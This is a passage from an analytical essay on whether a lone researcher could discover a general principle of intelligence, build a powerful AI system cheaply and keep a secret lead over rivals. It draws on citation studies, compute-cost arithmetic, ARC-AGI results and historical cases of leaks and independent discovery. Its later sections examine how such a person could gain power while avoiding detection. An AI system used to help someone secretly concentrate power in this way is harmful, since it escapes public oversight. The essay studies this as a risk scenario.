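F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, B the number that cite both, and R the number that cite only the references. If 60 later papers cite only the paper, 10 cite both and 30 cite only the references, D is (60 − 10)/100, or 0.5. A high score suggests that the paper has replaced the work it cites, and a negative score suggests that it has built on that work.

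Wu, Wang and Evans (2017), in *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*, applied this index to papers, patents and software. *Nature* published a version of the work in 2019, and it became the best-known evidence in favour of the lone discoverer. Solo authors were as likely as teams of five to write a paper in the top 5% for citations, and 72% more likely to write one in the top 5% for disruption. Nearly two thirds of the overall effect remained when the researchers compared each scientist's work across teams of different sizes and controlled for subject matter. Small teams also drew more on old and unpopular ideas, and waited longer for recognition. The pattern held in 90% of disciplines, but engineering and computing were among the exceptions, so the study lacks this evidence for the field where the scenario takes place. Wu and colleagues attributed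 these exceptions to their database, which covered journals, while those fields publish mostly at conferences.

In October 2026 two Princeton sociologists disputed the whole finding in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (Huang and Xie, 2026). They pointed out that big teams list more references, and that a longer list automatically lowers a paper's disruption score because later papers are more likely to cite at least one item on it. When they randomly deleted references from team papers until the lists were about as long as those of solo authors, disruption rose with team size. They also devised a new index that compares a paper with each of its references separately and averages the results. On that index, the mean score rose from 0.19 for solo authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more. Papers that won a Nobel Prize had 6.45 authors on average, compared with 2.22 for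 papers from the same fields and decades. But a few physics experiments with hundreds of authors could raise that average considerably, so the typical prize-winning paper may have had a much smaller team.

Wu and two co-authors replied the same month in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science* (Lin, Yang and Wu, 2026). Their example was a 1995 paper on cooling sodium atoms until they merge into a single quantum state. The work won a share of a Nobel Prize, but it extended what another group had just done with rubidium. The old index gives the paper −0.55, which fits that history, while the new one gives it +0.61. A reference can pull the new score below zero only if it has more than half as many citations as the paper itself. Most references on any list have too few, so they pull the average up. Lin and colleagues also compared papers with equal numbers of references and found that team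 papers were still more likely to be in the bottom 5% on the old index, the group that most clearly builds on earlier work.

The reply seriously weakens the new index, but it doesn't restore the case for the lone discoverer. A solo author who writes fewer papers at the bottom of the scale does not necessarily write more at the top, where a general principle of intelligence would be. Until somebody repeats the comparison at the top, the 72% advantage is too uncertain to offset much of the 6.3-to-1 disadvantage in citations.

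### Why nobody has found it already

If one person could discover a general principle of intelligence, then thousands of well-paid people have missed it. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who used to work at OpenAI, is known for making this argument. Byrnes, who disagrees with him, summarizes the objection in *Foom & Doom 1* as the claim that if a different and much more powerful kind of AI existed, someone would already have found it.

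The economic reasoning is that when a method could earn billions, many people look for it and sell the first crude version that works. Others see the profits and join in, and each improves the method a little. The complete method is therefore the work of many people, and there is never one large discovery for a single person to make.

Byrnes concedes that technologies with extreme profit potential rarely arrive suddenly, years after somebody could have invented them, but he thinks some have. His examples are wheels on suitcases, the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025, Bitcoin and, arguably, the nuclear chain reaction.

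The suitcase is the most famous of these and the least like AI. Bernard Sadow applied for his American patent on wheeled luggage in 1970, more than five thousand years after the invention of the wheel. But hardly anyone was looking for the idea, no company had a large research staff working on suitcases, and the reward was a share of the luggage trade. The torpedo bat, which has more of its wood where the batter usually meets the ball, comes from a richer industry, but clubs spend their money on players and very little on the physics of bats.

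Bitcoin is a better match. Its inventor, known only by the pseudonym Satoshi Nakamoto, described it in nine pages in 2008. Most of its parts were at least ten years old, and a small community of programmers had been trying to make digital money for even longer. So one person, or a few, can put known parts together in a way that specialists have missed, and the result can be worth a fortune. But the community was tiny compared with AI research, and no large firm was competing with it.

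The chain reaction is different, because physicists could hardly have thought of it much earlier. Leo Szilard conceived the idea in 1933, the year after the discovery of the neutron. Byrnes accepts this and argues that if missing knowledge held up the chain reaction, some missing knowledge may be holding up the next kind of AI. That's a fair explanation of why nobody has found the principle yet. It gives less support to the idea that one person could find it first, since the missing knowledge would probably reach everyone who reads the journals at about the same time.

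Byrnes also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. A short proof may exist, though nobody has found one despite a million-dollar prize. An incomplete proof would win nothing, but a learning algorithm four fifths as good as the best possible one would sell very well. Much of the disagreement is about whether the principle, like a proof, would be useless until it was complete.

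One reader of Byrnes's post thought that a weaker version of the algorithm would come first, and that companies would combine it with language models and run it on huge clusters more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming computer. Another argued that evolution works by small steps, each of which has to be useful, so the brain's algorithm must contain many separately useful parts. A third replied that engineers also developed the steam engine step by step, but someone who copies a modern one piece by piece may find that it doesn't move until the last piece is in. Byrnes answers that early versions will exist but will do nothing impressive that language models can't already do, so few people will notice them.

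The amount of money in AI is also weaker evidence than it seems, because most of it pays for bigger and better language models. Far fewer people are looking for a principle of a quite different kind. Christiano's objection makes it very unlikely that everyone has missed an idea that is easy to test and immediately profitable, but it has much less force against an idea that looks like a failure until it is almost finished. A stubborn individual might even have an advantage with such an idea, since a company would probably cancel the project.

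### Two individuals and a puzzle test

Two recent results in AI come from individuals. Both involve ARC-AGI, a series of tests in which each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid.

In October 2025 Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, of a Samsung laboratory in Montreal, published the Tiny Recursive Model, a very small network that does surprisingly well at this. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) reported scores of 45% on the first version of the test and 8% on the harder second version. The network did better than most large language models, though it had less than 0.01% of their parameters (adjustable weights). It keeps a provisional answer and a scratchpad of numbers, updates the scratchpad several times, uses it to revise the answer, and then repeats the process.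 Every round uses the same two layers, so a network of 7 million parameters can carry out a long chain of steps.

Much of this came from an earlier system, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, which already had the loop, the small size and the training on about a thousand examples. Its designers, inspired by the brain, used two networks that ran at different speeds. *Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid* (2026) reports that it scored 40.3% on the first version of ARC-AGI with 27 million parameters. Jolicoeur-Martineau's main contribution was to find out how much of it she could remove. One network did better than two, and adding more scratchpads lowered accuracy from 87.4% to 77.6%, according to *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026).

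This is the sort of discovery the scenario requires, a simplification that one person can describe in a few pages and that beats far larger systems. But the model is narrow. It needs separate training for each kind of puzzle, and a copy trained on Sudoku can't solve mazes or hold a conversation. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* describes at least seven related designs by other researchers, which are also mostly variations on the loop. She also wasn't fully a lone researcher, since Samsung employed her.

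Johan Land does fit the description. On 3 February 2026 he had the top verified score on ARC-AGI-2, 72.9%, at $38.99 per puzzle. The best single models from the big companies scored about 54%. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes his program, which has language models attack each puzzle separately in words, as a picture and by writing code. A judge model then reads all the attempts together, with their full reasoning, and picks the best. The usual method is to vote, taking the most common answer. If six attempts out of ten make the same mistake, a vote gets the puzzle wrong, but a judge that reads the reasoning can still choose one of the other four.

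Land contributed the search and the judging, but he relied for intelligence on models that other people had trained at enormous expense. He designed the system for a single test. He reported that detailed instructions and repeated polishing of an answer both made the attempts more alike and the results worse. On 12 February, nine days after his result, Google reported 84.6% for a new version of its Gemini system.

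These cases show that an individual can still beat the large companies on a test that many people care about. But Land's method depended on the companies' models, and Jolicoeur-Martineau's worked without them only because it handled such a narrow range of tasks. A general principle would have to work without those models, as hers did, but on a much wider range of tasks than either method handled.

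### How many ideas are missing

Some well-known people in the field think only a little is missing. John Carmack, who programmed the games Doom and Quake and founded an AGI company in 2022, said in a 2023 interview that he expected AGI to require fewer than six key insights, each short enough to fit on the back of an envelope. He thought the finished program might be tens of thousands of lines long, which one person could write. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who left in 2024 to start Safe Superintelligence, said in November 2025 that an age of scaling was giving way to a new age of research. He thinks models generalize much worse than people. He later added that making them bigger would keep helping, but something important would still be missing.

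Both men know the technology well and have started companies that depend on their being right. Their opinions are better evidence that good researchers find the idea plausible than that it is true. Carmack also expected the insights to work together with large numbers of graphics processors. Neither man has claimed that one person will find everything that's missing.

The number of missing ideas matters less to a lone researcher if other people find and publish most of them. Suppose six are missing and lone researchers make one such discovery in twenty. The chance that they make all six is one in 64 million, but once other people have published five, the chance that a lone researcher supplies the last is 5%, the same as if only one had ever been missing. Yudkowsky's basement team worked in much this way. But everyone else who has read the same five papers is also one idea away. And the frontier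 developers now keep much of what they learn to themselves, so an outsider may be two or three ideas behind without knowing it.

### Research agents

One researcher with a good idea can now do work that used to need a small team, because AI agents can write the programs, run the experiments and plot the results. These agents are language models that carry out long tasks with tools such as a code editor.

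Kirgis and colleagues tested how far this goes in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, whose answers the agents couldn't look up, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of compute. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the output. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the questions. Two papers are a very small sample, and stronger models have come out since July 2026, but the result suggests that agents can do the engineering a lone researcher lacks the staff for, though not the research the scenario expects her to do herself.

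Whether this improves her odds depends on how much it helps everyone else. If independent researchers make a serious attempts a year and companies make b, and every attempt is equally likely to succeed, then

chance that an independent is first = a / (a + b)

With made-up figures of 100 attempts against 1,900, the chance is 5%. The table shows what agents might do to it.

| What agents change | Independents' attempts | Companies' attempts | Chance an independent is first |
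|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 100 | 1,900 | 5% |
| everyone gets ten times as much done | 1,000 | 19,000 | 5% |
| independents gain ten times, companies only twice, because they already had engineers | 1,000 | 3,800 | 21% |
| agents also supply the ideas, and companies run far more of them | 1,000 | 1,900,000 | 0.05% |

The results from Kirgis and colleagues fit the third row best. As long as agents can build but not invent, they reduce the advantage companies get from large staffs, which improves the lone researcher's chances. Byrnes expects things to stay roughly like this. He thinks language models will help people find the next kind of AI the way search engines and programming libraries have helped, but won't find it themselves.

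If he is wrong, the fourth row applies, and someone at a company will most likely find the principle. Frontier developers run far more agents than any individual could afford, and they usually have their newest models for weeks or months before outsiders can pay to use them.

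## Whether one person could build the system

The first person to find the principle has a description of it a few pages long. To build a system from it, she has to write the program, tune it, find data, train it and give it some way of affecting the world, with a private individual's time and money.

### From a description to a working system

Implementation means writing code that carries out the method and runs fast on the available chips. Tuning means choosing the settings the theory leaves open, such as how far to adjust the weights after each error. The system then needs chips to train on and either data to learn from or somewhere to practise. Once trained, it can answer questions, but an owner who wants to use it to build a company or a weapon also needs tools, accounts, money and people willing to do the work.

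A good idea can perform badly because it is poorly tuned. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) rebuilt an older type of language model and trained it on modern data. The standard recipe for that model switches off random parts of the network during training, which stops it from memorizing a small data set. On a large data set this only made the model worse, and leaving it out cut the error score from 6.5 to 5.9. The team also struggled to train a newer type of model with an old, simple method of adjusting the weights. Researchers had long thought that method inferior, until others found settings that made it almost as good as the alternative. If a lone researcher's first version performs badly, the cause may be a bad principle or just one bad setting, and she has no colleagues who have seen the problem before.

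*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) describes nanochat, a small language model written by Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI. It trains in three hours on eight H100s, Nvidia chips for data centres, at a cost of $73. On a set of reasoning and knowledge tests it equals GPT-2, which cost OpenAI about $43,000 to train in 2019. Byrnes roughly splits this 600-fold saving into a factor of 6 for cheaper hardware, 8 for better data, 5 for better learning methods and 2.5 for code that suits the chips better. If he is right, data helped more than algorithms did. A good programmer can now train a complete language model cheaply, but Karpathy was following a recipe that thousands of people had spent years debugging, and a new principle would not come with such a recipe.

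### The arithmetic analogy

Karnofsky expected the system to be quick to build. In his emails with Tallinn, he gave the example of arithmetic, at which computers passed humans practically overnight once they had the procedure.

Merchants and astronomers had reliable methods of adding and multiplying thousands of years before machines could carry them out at superhuman speed. Charles Babbage designed a machine for calculating tables in the 1820s, and the British government spent about £17,000 on it before giving up in 1842. ENIAC, which engineers at the University of Pennsylvania finished in 1945, did about 5,000 additions a second, far faster than any human. With intelligence, powerful chips may come before the idea, which would make a sudden jump more likely than it was for arithmetic.

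The analogy is weaker for learning. A long-division program is complete once it is written, but a learning program still needs training. Its faults are also harder to find. Anyone can catch a faulty adding machine by checking its sums by hand, but a faulty learning program usually still learns something, only less than it should, and the programmer has no correct version to compare it with.

Even a known procedure that involves no learning may take decades to work well. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon explained how a computer could play chess by looking ahead and scoring the positions it might reach. Deep Blue used the same general approach when it beat Kasparov in 1997, after 47 years of faster chips, better search methods and adjustments to the scoring.

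Tallinn doubted that anyone would simply "design an algorithm, enter it into machine, press f5 to run". He expected the long rounds of trial and revision typical of complex software. The history of machine learning since 2011 supports his view, though researchers in that period were working without a general principle of intelligence.

### The price of one lifetime

Nobody knows how much compute the system would need, but the human brain is a working example to start from. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, consulted more than thirty experts and considered four ways of estimating the brain's computing power. One multiplies the number of signals that reach synapses, the junctions between nerve cells, each second (perhaps 10¹⁴) by the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) a computer needs to imitate the effect of one signal (perhaps 1 to 100). Another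 compares the traffic between brain cells with the traffic inside computers, and gives very rough figures from 10¹⁴ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP a second.

Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is more likely than not enough to match the brain, given the right software, which may be very hard to create. He saw a less than 10% chance that matching the brain takes more than 10²¹ FLOP per second.

A person who has lived for 10⁹ seconds is about 32 years old. If a system learned as much from its experience as that person, and learning cost no more than running the brain does, its training would take

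10¹⁵ FLOP a second × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP

An H100 can do at most about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second. Real programs leave chips idle part of the time, and reaching 40% of the maximum is respectable. At that rate, each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so the training takes 2.5 × 10⁹ chip-seconds, or about 694,000 chip-hours. Eight chips would need about ten years, and a thousand chips about 29 days. Karpathy's early 2026 figure of $73 for 24 chip-hours is about $3 per chip-hour. At that price, the training would cost about $2.1 million.

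This is a small run by industry standards. *How Fast Can Algorithms Advance Capabilities*, from the research institute Epoch AI, gives 2.788 million chip-hours for the final training run of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model famous for its low cost, and about 30.84 million for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Training GPT-4 took about twenty times as much compute as the example. Epoch estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or five hundred times as much as the example. At $3 a chip-hour, the GPT-4 run would cost about $42 million and the Grok 4 run about $1 billion.

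A programmer who had sold a successful company could pay $2.1 million for the run, though two friends living on their savings could not. The price is also falling. Epoch estimates that a dollar buys 30% more compute each year. If that trend continues, the same run will cost about $560,000 in five years.

All of this depends on the figure for the brain, which could be wrong by a factor of thousands.

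| Brain (FLOP a second) | Training (FLOP) | Cost at $3 a chip-hour |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 10²² | $21,000 |
| 10¹⁵ | 10²⁴ | $2.1 million |
| 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ | $210 million |
| 10¹⁸ | 10²⁷ | $2.1 billion |
| 10²¹ | 10³⁰ | $2.1 trillion |

AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* quotes still higher estimates, published by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom in 2008, for simulating a whole brain. They range from 10¹⁸ FLOP a second for a simulation that tracks only the firing of cells to 10²² for one that includes the cells' electrical behaviour in detail and 10²⁵ for one that adds their chemistry. These estimates are for copying a brain without knowing which details matter. Someone who had the principle would know what to leave out, so the top rows of the table are more relevant to her. Even then, a method that suits nerve cells may run badly on chips.

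The example assumes efficient code and a single successful run. Byrnes thinks that polishing a slapdash early implementation can make it about twenty times as fast. Without that polishing, the run would cost about $42 million instead of $2.1 million, and a researcher who needed several full-sized attempts would pay that for each one.

Speed is another difficulty. On a thousand chips, the system would go through 32 years of experience in a month, about 400 times as fast as a person. It could read books and watch films at that rate, but no robot arm or human teacher could keep up. One workaround is to run 400 copies side by side and merge what they learn. Engineers do something similar with today's networks, but nobody knows whether it would work with an undiscovered algorithm.

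The system also has to fit in memory. A human brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses, and one reader of Byrnes's 2025 post pointed out that storing each as a single byte takes 100 terabytes. A standard H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so storing the system alone would take 1,250 of them. The ten-year run on eight chips is therefore impossible unless a much more compact version works equally well.

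### Byrnes's estimates

Byrnes expects the system to need much less computing power. He guesses that one gaming graphics card could run a human-level AI at human speed, and could even train it from scratch over many months. He expects researchers to use about ten H100s instead and to reach adult ability from scratch in perhaps two weeks. He estimates that training would take a thousandth of the compute used for the largest language models in 2022, or about 2 × 10²² FLOP, which would cost $42,000 at $3 a chip-hour.

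Spread over 10⁹ seconds, that is 2 × 10¹³ FLOP a second, a fiftieth of the figure in the example. Byrnes bases this estimate on his own view of which calculations the brain performs, and he calls it a guess. He also argues that the compute needs of language models can't be used to estimate those of a different learning algorithm, because even two kinds of language model can improve at different rates as compute grows. That's a good reason to be uncertain, but it doesn't make a low figure more likely than a high one.

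His estimate of the labour is just as low, at between zero and thirty person-years to get from the first impressive results to an AI that far surpasses people in almost everything. He compares this with *AI 2027*, a well-known forecast from April 2025, which he reads as estimating millions of person-years for the same step.

Byrnes's main reason is that language models learn by imitating what people have written, which gives them useful abilities early but makes it hard for them to go beyond what people know. A brain-like system would have to work things out for itself from the start, so he expects few people to notice the early versions. By the time it could do serious intellectual work, it would already have what it needed to go further. He compares it to AlphaZero, which was hard to bring up to the level of a skilled chess player but then needed little extra work to become far better than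 any human.

He also thinks that most later improvements would be easy. Developers could add more neurons, run the system faster or make copies of it. If they got stuck, they could look for tricks in about 100,000 neuroscience papers, which would make more sense once someone understood the overall design. They also wouldn't need a new project for every job. He expects that a company that wanted a language model to manage a restaurant would collect files from successful restaurants or build a simulated one for it to practise in, whereas a person just learns the job.

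Byrnes challenges anyone who expects slower progress to name an obstacle that would let a system do impressive work but then keep it below superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of effort. He can't think of one. But people often discover obstacles only when they reach them. Self-driving car engineers had impressive demonstrations long before they had a product, and much of the delay came from rare situations that nobody had listed in advance.

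The AlphaZero comparison also supports only part of his case. AlphaZero passed the best existing chess program after about four hours of training, which shows that the final stage of development can be short. But a team at DeepMind built it, and training used about 5,000 of Google's specialized chips to generate practice games.

Even if Byrnes is right, the upper end of his estimate is too much work for one person. Finishing thirty person-years of work in the two years he allows would take fifteen people, though AI agents could do some of the engineering. His estimate also counts only the work after the first impressive results, and he thinks most of the work comes before them. Others might publish some of that earlier work, but the lone researcher would have to recognize the right idea while it still looked useless.

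### Improvements that need scale

A good idea for improving language models might look useless at first because some better methods have an advantage that grows with the compute used, so small experiments understate it. Forethought, a research organization that studies the arrival of advanced AI, compares these methods with ordinary improvements in *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*. An ordinary improvement might halve the compute needed at any scale, while a scale-dependent one might halve it in a small experiment and cut it a thousandfold in a very large one.

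Gundlach and colleagues started from an earlier estimate that better algorithms had made training language models 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find the source of this gain, they took a small modern transformer and put back older components one at a time. After each change, they measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same accuracy. Most changes made less than a twofold difference, and all of them together made less than a tenfold difference.

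They then compared transformers with LSTMs, the design that transformers replaced. An LSTM reads a text word by word and keeps a running memory of it, while a transformer can compare all the words with one another directly. They trained both at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. They calculated that it would need about 77 times as much at 2017 budgets.

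Both designs followed a scaling law, with compute in place of data:

error = A × C^(−α)

where C is the compute, A is a constant, and the error is whatever remains above a minimum that no model can avoid. The exponent α was about 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for transformers. The transformer's advantage therefore grows in proportion to C^(1 − 0.067/0.093), or about C^0.28, with C as the compute given to the LSTM. Every tenfold increase in compute nearly doubles it.

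Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to 2023 budgets and estimated that efficiency had improved by a total factor of 3,360. The switch to transformers contributed a factor of 352, a better rule for balancing model size against the amount of data contributed 3.7, and ordinary improvements contributed 2.6. These figures are rough because 2023 budgets were thousands of times larger than those of the experiments. Changing the difference between the two exponents by a quarter gives totals from 485 to 35,860. The two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the gain whichever value they used.

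To see what this means for someone on a small budget, suppose a new method is exactly as good as the old one at 10²⁰ FLOP and its advantage doubles with every tenfold increase in compute.

| Size of test (FLOP) | Cost at $3 a chip-hour | Compute the new method needs |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | $2 | four times as much as the old |
| 10²⁰ | $210 | the same |
| 10²² | $21,000 | a quarter as much |
| 10²⁴ | $2.1 million | a sixteenth as much |

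A researcher who spent two dollars testing the idea would probably drop it. Even a $21,000 test could mislead her, because the old method has had years of tuning and hers has had none, which could easily hide a fourfold advantage. With a large budget, she would hardly need to be careful. Forethought points out that at today's scale, a badly made transformer would still beat an LSTM by perhaps a hundredfold.

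Some improvements matter mainly at large scale. Forethought reports that the better rule for balancing model size and training data makes almost no difference at about 10²⁰ FLOP but is worth roughly a factor of ten at the largest scales. Researchers followed the older rule until 2022. Byrnes suspects that the mistake had mattered little until then, and that finding it took a series of very expensive training runs. Epoch AI likewise notes that the improvements that helped DeepSeek most work best at scale.

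A careful researcher can partly avoid this problem by measuring how quickly each method improves rather than which is ahead. Gundlach and colleagues ran their final experiments in three days on eight V100s, chips Nvidia introduced in 2017, so this kind of test is well within a private budget. But they already knew which design had won and could use published recipes for both. Someone with a new method would first have to find good settings for it at every size, and a small error in the estimated rate of improvement would change the forecast enormously.

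Byrnes thinks the same study supports him. He estimates that learning methods have improved about tenfold since 2018, excluding the gains from the transformer and the corrected rule. He concludes that people get close to the best possible version of a method soon after they have the right idea, without thousands of person-years of small improvements. He doesn't regard this as very strong evidence. The study supports his low estimate of the labour, but it counts against the idea that inexpensive tests will reveal a good method.

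He could reply that his algorithm would need so little compute that even a full-sized test would be cheap. But the brain is a reason for caution. Forethought notes that the human brain is largely a scaled-up primate brain, yet people can do many things that no other primate can. A mouse has about a thousandth as many neurons as a person, so a researcher who could only afford a mouse-sized version of the right algorithm might see nothing that anyone would pay for.

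### Jumps in past technologies

Other technologies have sometimes improved suddenly. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* used 21 case studies to examine 38 trends, including bridge length and the speed of Atlantic crossings. It projected each trend forward from past data and calculated how many years of progress at the old rate a single advance had delivered. Ten years or more counted as a substantial jump, and a hundred or more as a large one. The investigation found 88 substantial jumps, 39 of them large, and traced them to 63 events.

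Many of these jumps depend on how one draws the earlier trend. Grace (2020), who worked on the study, counted ten events that clearly delivered more than a century of progress at once, and five that clearly delivered between ten and a hundred years. In the other 48 cases, the earlier trend was too unclear for the jump to be remarkable. She warned in *Discontinuous progress in history* that much of the data was somewhat unreliable and that the methods required many judgements. The researchers also looked mainly at technologies that someone had suggested had advanced suddenly, so the share of trends with a jump is weak evidence about technology in general.

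The largest jumps usually had large organizations behind them. *Discover* magazine reported the study's early results, in which the first nuclear weapons represented about 6,000 years of earlier progress in explosives. Szilard thought of the chain reaction by himself, but the American bomb project employed more than 100,000 people. A Soviet state programme produced the R-7, the first intercontinental missile, which represented about 500 years of progress according to AI Impacts (2015). Record-breaking bridges also needed huge budgets and workforces, regardless of who designed them.

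Penicillin is the best-known case of one person's discovery. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of the mould in 1928, but a team at Oxford and several American drug companies needed until the mid-1940s to produce enough for ordinary patients. AI Impacts found that penicillin did not cause a sudden drop in American syphilis deaths equal to more than ten years of progress at the previous rate.

One person's chances of building the system depend heavily on whether a small version would show what a large one could do. The discovery of high-temperature superconductors comes closest to the scenario. In 1986 Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller found a ceramic that lost all electrical resistance at a higher temperature than any material known before, and other groups soon found better ones. AI Impacts counts the resulting improvement as a large jump. Both men worked for IBM, so they don't quite meet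 the definition of a lone researcher, but the two of them made the discovery with fairly ordinary laboratory equipment. That was possible because a small pellet of the ceramic loses its resistance at the same temperature as a tonne of it. A piece of uranium below the critical mass, by contrast, can't sustain a chain reaction at all.

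## How long others would take to catch up

In a 1986 paper, Bednorz and Müller described a ceramic that lost its electrical resistance at about 35 degrees above absolute zero. By the end of January 1987, physicists in Alabama and Texas had a related material that did so at 93 degrees, because anyone who had read the paper knew what kind of substance to try. Bednorz and Müller won the Nobel Prize that year, but they had been ahead for only a few months.

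A researcher who wanted power rather than recognition would keep her discovery secret. Her lead time runs from the day her system first works to the day a rival has an equally capable one. Secrecy can lengthen this lead, but it blocks only some of the ways rivals can catch up.

### What silence can stop

Ideas spread through publications, staff who change jobs, copied products and theft. Publication is the easiest of these to prevent. A lone researcher also has no staff for a rival to hire, but if two friends share the discovery, one may quarrel with the other or confide in a spouse. Engineers can copy a language model by asking it many questions and training another model on the answers, which is called distillation. This requires access to the model, so they can't use it to copy a system that only its owner uses.

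Theft is harder to rule out. The researcher's obscurity offers some protection, but she has no security staff, and her code is on rented computers. If she uses a commercial AI agent to write the program, the files it works on pass through the servers of a company that would pay a great deal for the idea. The company probably has no reason to look at them until she does something remarkable.

When well-known scientists stop publishing, others can infer that their work has become secret, but an outsider who has never published gives them no such clue. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American and British journals had stopped printing papers on nuclear fission. He concluded that the work had become secret and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb project.

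Keeping the discovery secret can't stop someone else from having the same idea. Secrecy may even keep rivals searching, since scientists usually move on to another problem when they hear that someone has solved the one they're working on.

She also has to use the system to gain power from it, and other people may notice the results. They could put a run of stock market profits down to luck, but not a series of inventions in unrelated fields. Rivals would then know that a solution exists and that the search is worth the money. After Hiroshima, every government knew that an atomic bomb could work. The Soviet Union tested one four years later, though it also had a great deal of help from spies.

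### Leaks from companies

The best-known figures on industrial leaks come from a 1985 paper by the economist Edwin Mansfield, based on data from 100 American firms. On average, rivals learned of a firm's decision to develop something within 12 to 18 months. Within about a year, they generally knew in detail how a new product or process worked.

These figures come from firms' own reports, and no firm knows everything its competitors know. They also cover only the time until rivals had the information, and matching the product took longer. In a 1981 study of 48 new products, Mansfield and two colleagues found that imitation took about 70% as long as the original development. At that rate, if the details of a three-year project leaked a year after it finished, a rival would need about two more years to copy it.

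Knowledge appears to spread more slowly when measured by citations. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* found that the most common delay before one company cited another's work was 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology. Between universities, it was about three years. But a citation appears only after someone has read the work, used it and published the result, so the knowledge must have arrived earlier.

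Company secrets leak mainly through people, such as engineers who change jobs, suppliers who need specifications, and colleagues who talk at conferences. A lone researcher has few such contacts, so she could well keep a secret for longer than the average firm Mansfield studied. The main risk to her lead is that someone else discovers the principle independently.

### How often two people find the same thing

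*Are Inventions Inevitable?* (Ogburn and Thomas, 1922) lists 148 inventions and discoveries that several people made independently at about the same time. According to *Convergence* (Kelly, 2010), the two sociologists searched scientists' biographies, letters and notebooks for cases between 1420 and 1901. Five men claimed to have invented the steamboat, and at least six said they had independently thought of running a railway on electricity. Ogburn and Thomas asked whether the electric railway wasn't inevitable once railways and electric motors existed.

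Such a list shows that simultaneous discovery happens, but not how often, because nobody counted the discoveries that only one person made. Some of the entries are also very broad. Six people can think of an electric railway without any of them building a working train, but the lone researcher loses her lead only to a rival with a working system.

The sociologist Robert Merton went further in 1961. *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes his hypothesis that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", and that those made only once are the exceptions that need explaining. Merton thought that in many of those cases, other scientists were close to the same discovery and gave up when they heard it had been made. This is plausible but hard to test, since almost any discoverer might have had a rival who gave up.

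Merton and Elinor Barber closely examined 264 multiple discoveries, but Merton (1963) acknowledged in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* that the records usually name only the people who succeeded. Without knowing how many others tried and failed, nobody can say how many competent researchers it takes to make a discovery likely within a given time. Merton also thought that a genius does the work of a considerable number of lesser scientists, who would eventually have made the same discoveries between them. Those scientists could still take years longer than the genius.

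Henry Cavendish's unpublished work on electricity shows how long a researcher who kept quiet could once stay ahead. In the early 1770s he measured how the force between electric charges weakens with distance, about 12 years before Charles-Augustin de Coulomb published the same law in 1785. In 1781 he found the relation between voltage and current that Georg Ohm published 46 years later, in 1827. Most physicists learned of Cavendish's results only when James Clerk Maxwell edited his papers in 1879. However, only a handful of people in Europe were studying electricity when Cavendish made these discoveries.

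*How common is independent discovery?*, from New Things Under the Sun, reviews later attempts to count all the ideas in a field, including those that only one person had. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 63% said that somebody had beaten them to a result at least once, and 1.2% said it had already happened on their current project. If those projects were half finished on average, the chance of being beaten during a whole project was about 2.5%.

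Structural biologists, who work out the shapes of proteins, have better data because they deposit their results in a shared database before publication. Even teams that lose a race therefore leave a record. Between 1999 and 2017, more than one team independently worked out the structure of 2.9% of the proteins. The figure for patents is much lower, about 0.02%. Officials settled 1,329 disputes over who had invented something first during a period with some 6.3 million successful applications.

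If an idea has a 2–3% chance each year of occurring to somebody else, the chance that nobody repeats it in twenty years is between 54% and 67%. Important ideas attract more people. For example, the most popular group of proteins drew almost fifty times as many submissions as the typical group. The review therefore also tries a rate of 10% a year for important discoveries, chosen as an illustration rather than measured. At that rate, there is only a 12% chance that nobody repeats a discovery in twenty years.

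Wars have provided a few natural experiments. After 1914, scientific journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and the topics of the two sides' papers drifted further apart every year, which suggests that their discoveries were not inevitable. When the Cold War ended, the American mathematician Persi Diaconis got help with a problem that had stumped him for twenty years, because Soviet mathematicians had already done a lot of work on similar problems.

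The review concludes that a discovery is least likely to be made by someone else as well when its importance becomes clear only afterwards. That would help the lone researcher if, as Byrnes expects, the right algorithm looks unimpressive until it is nearly complete. But she loses this protection once she openly uses the algorithm, because everyone can then see its importance.

### A secret that lasted three and a half years

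One well-documented secret lead belonged to GCHQ, the British agency that breaks foreign codes and protects the government's own. Until the 1970s, people had to share a secret key before they could exchange coded messages, and delivering keys to an army with thousands of radios was slow and expensive. In 1969 James Ellis, an engineer at GCHQ, began to wonder whether the receiver could do part of the encrypting. A wartime report from Bell Telephone Laboratories had described a listener who adds noise to the line, which only he can later subtract.

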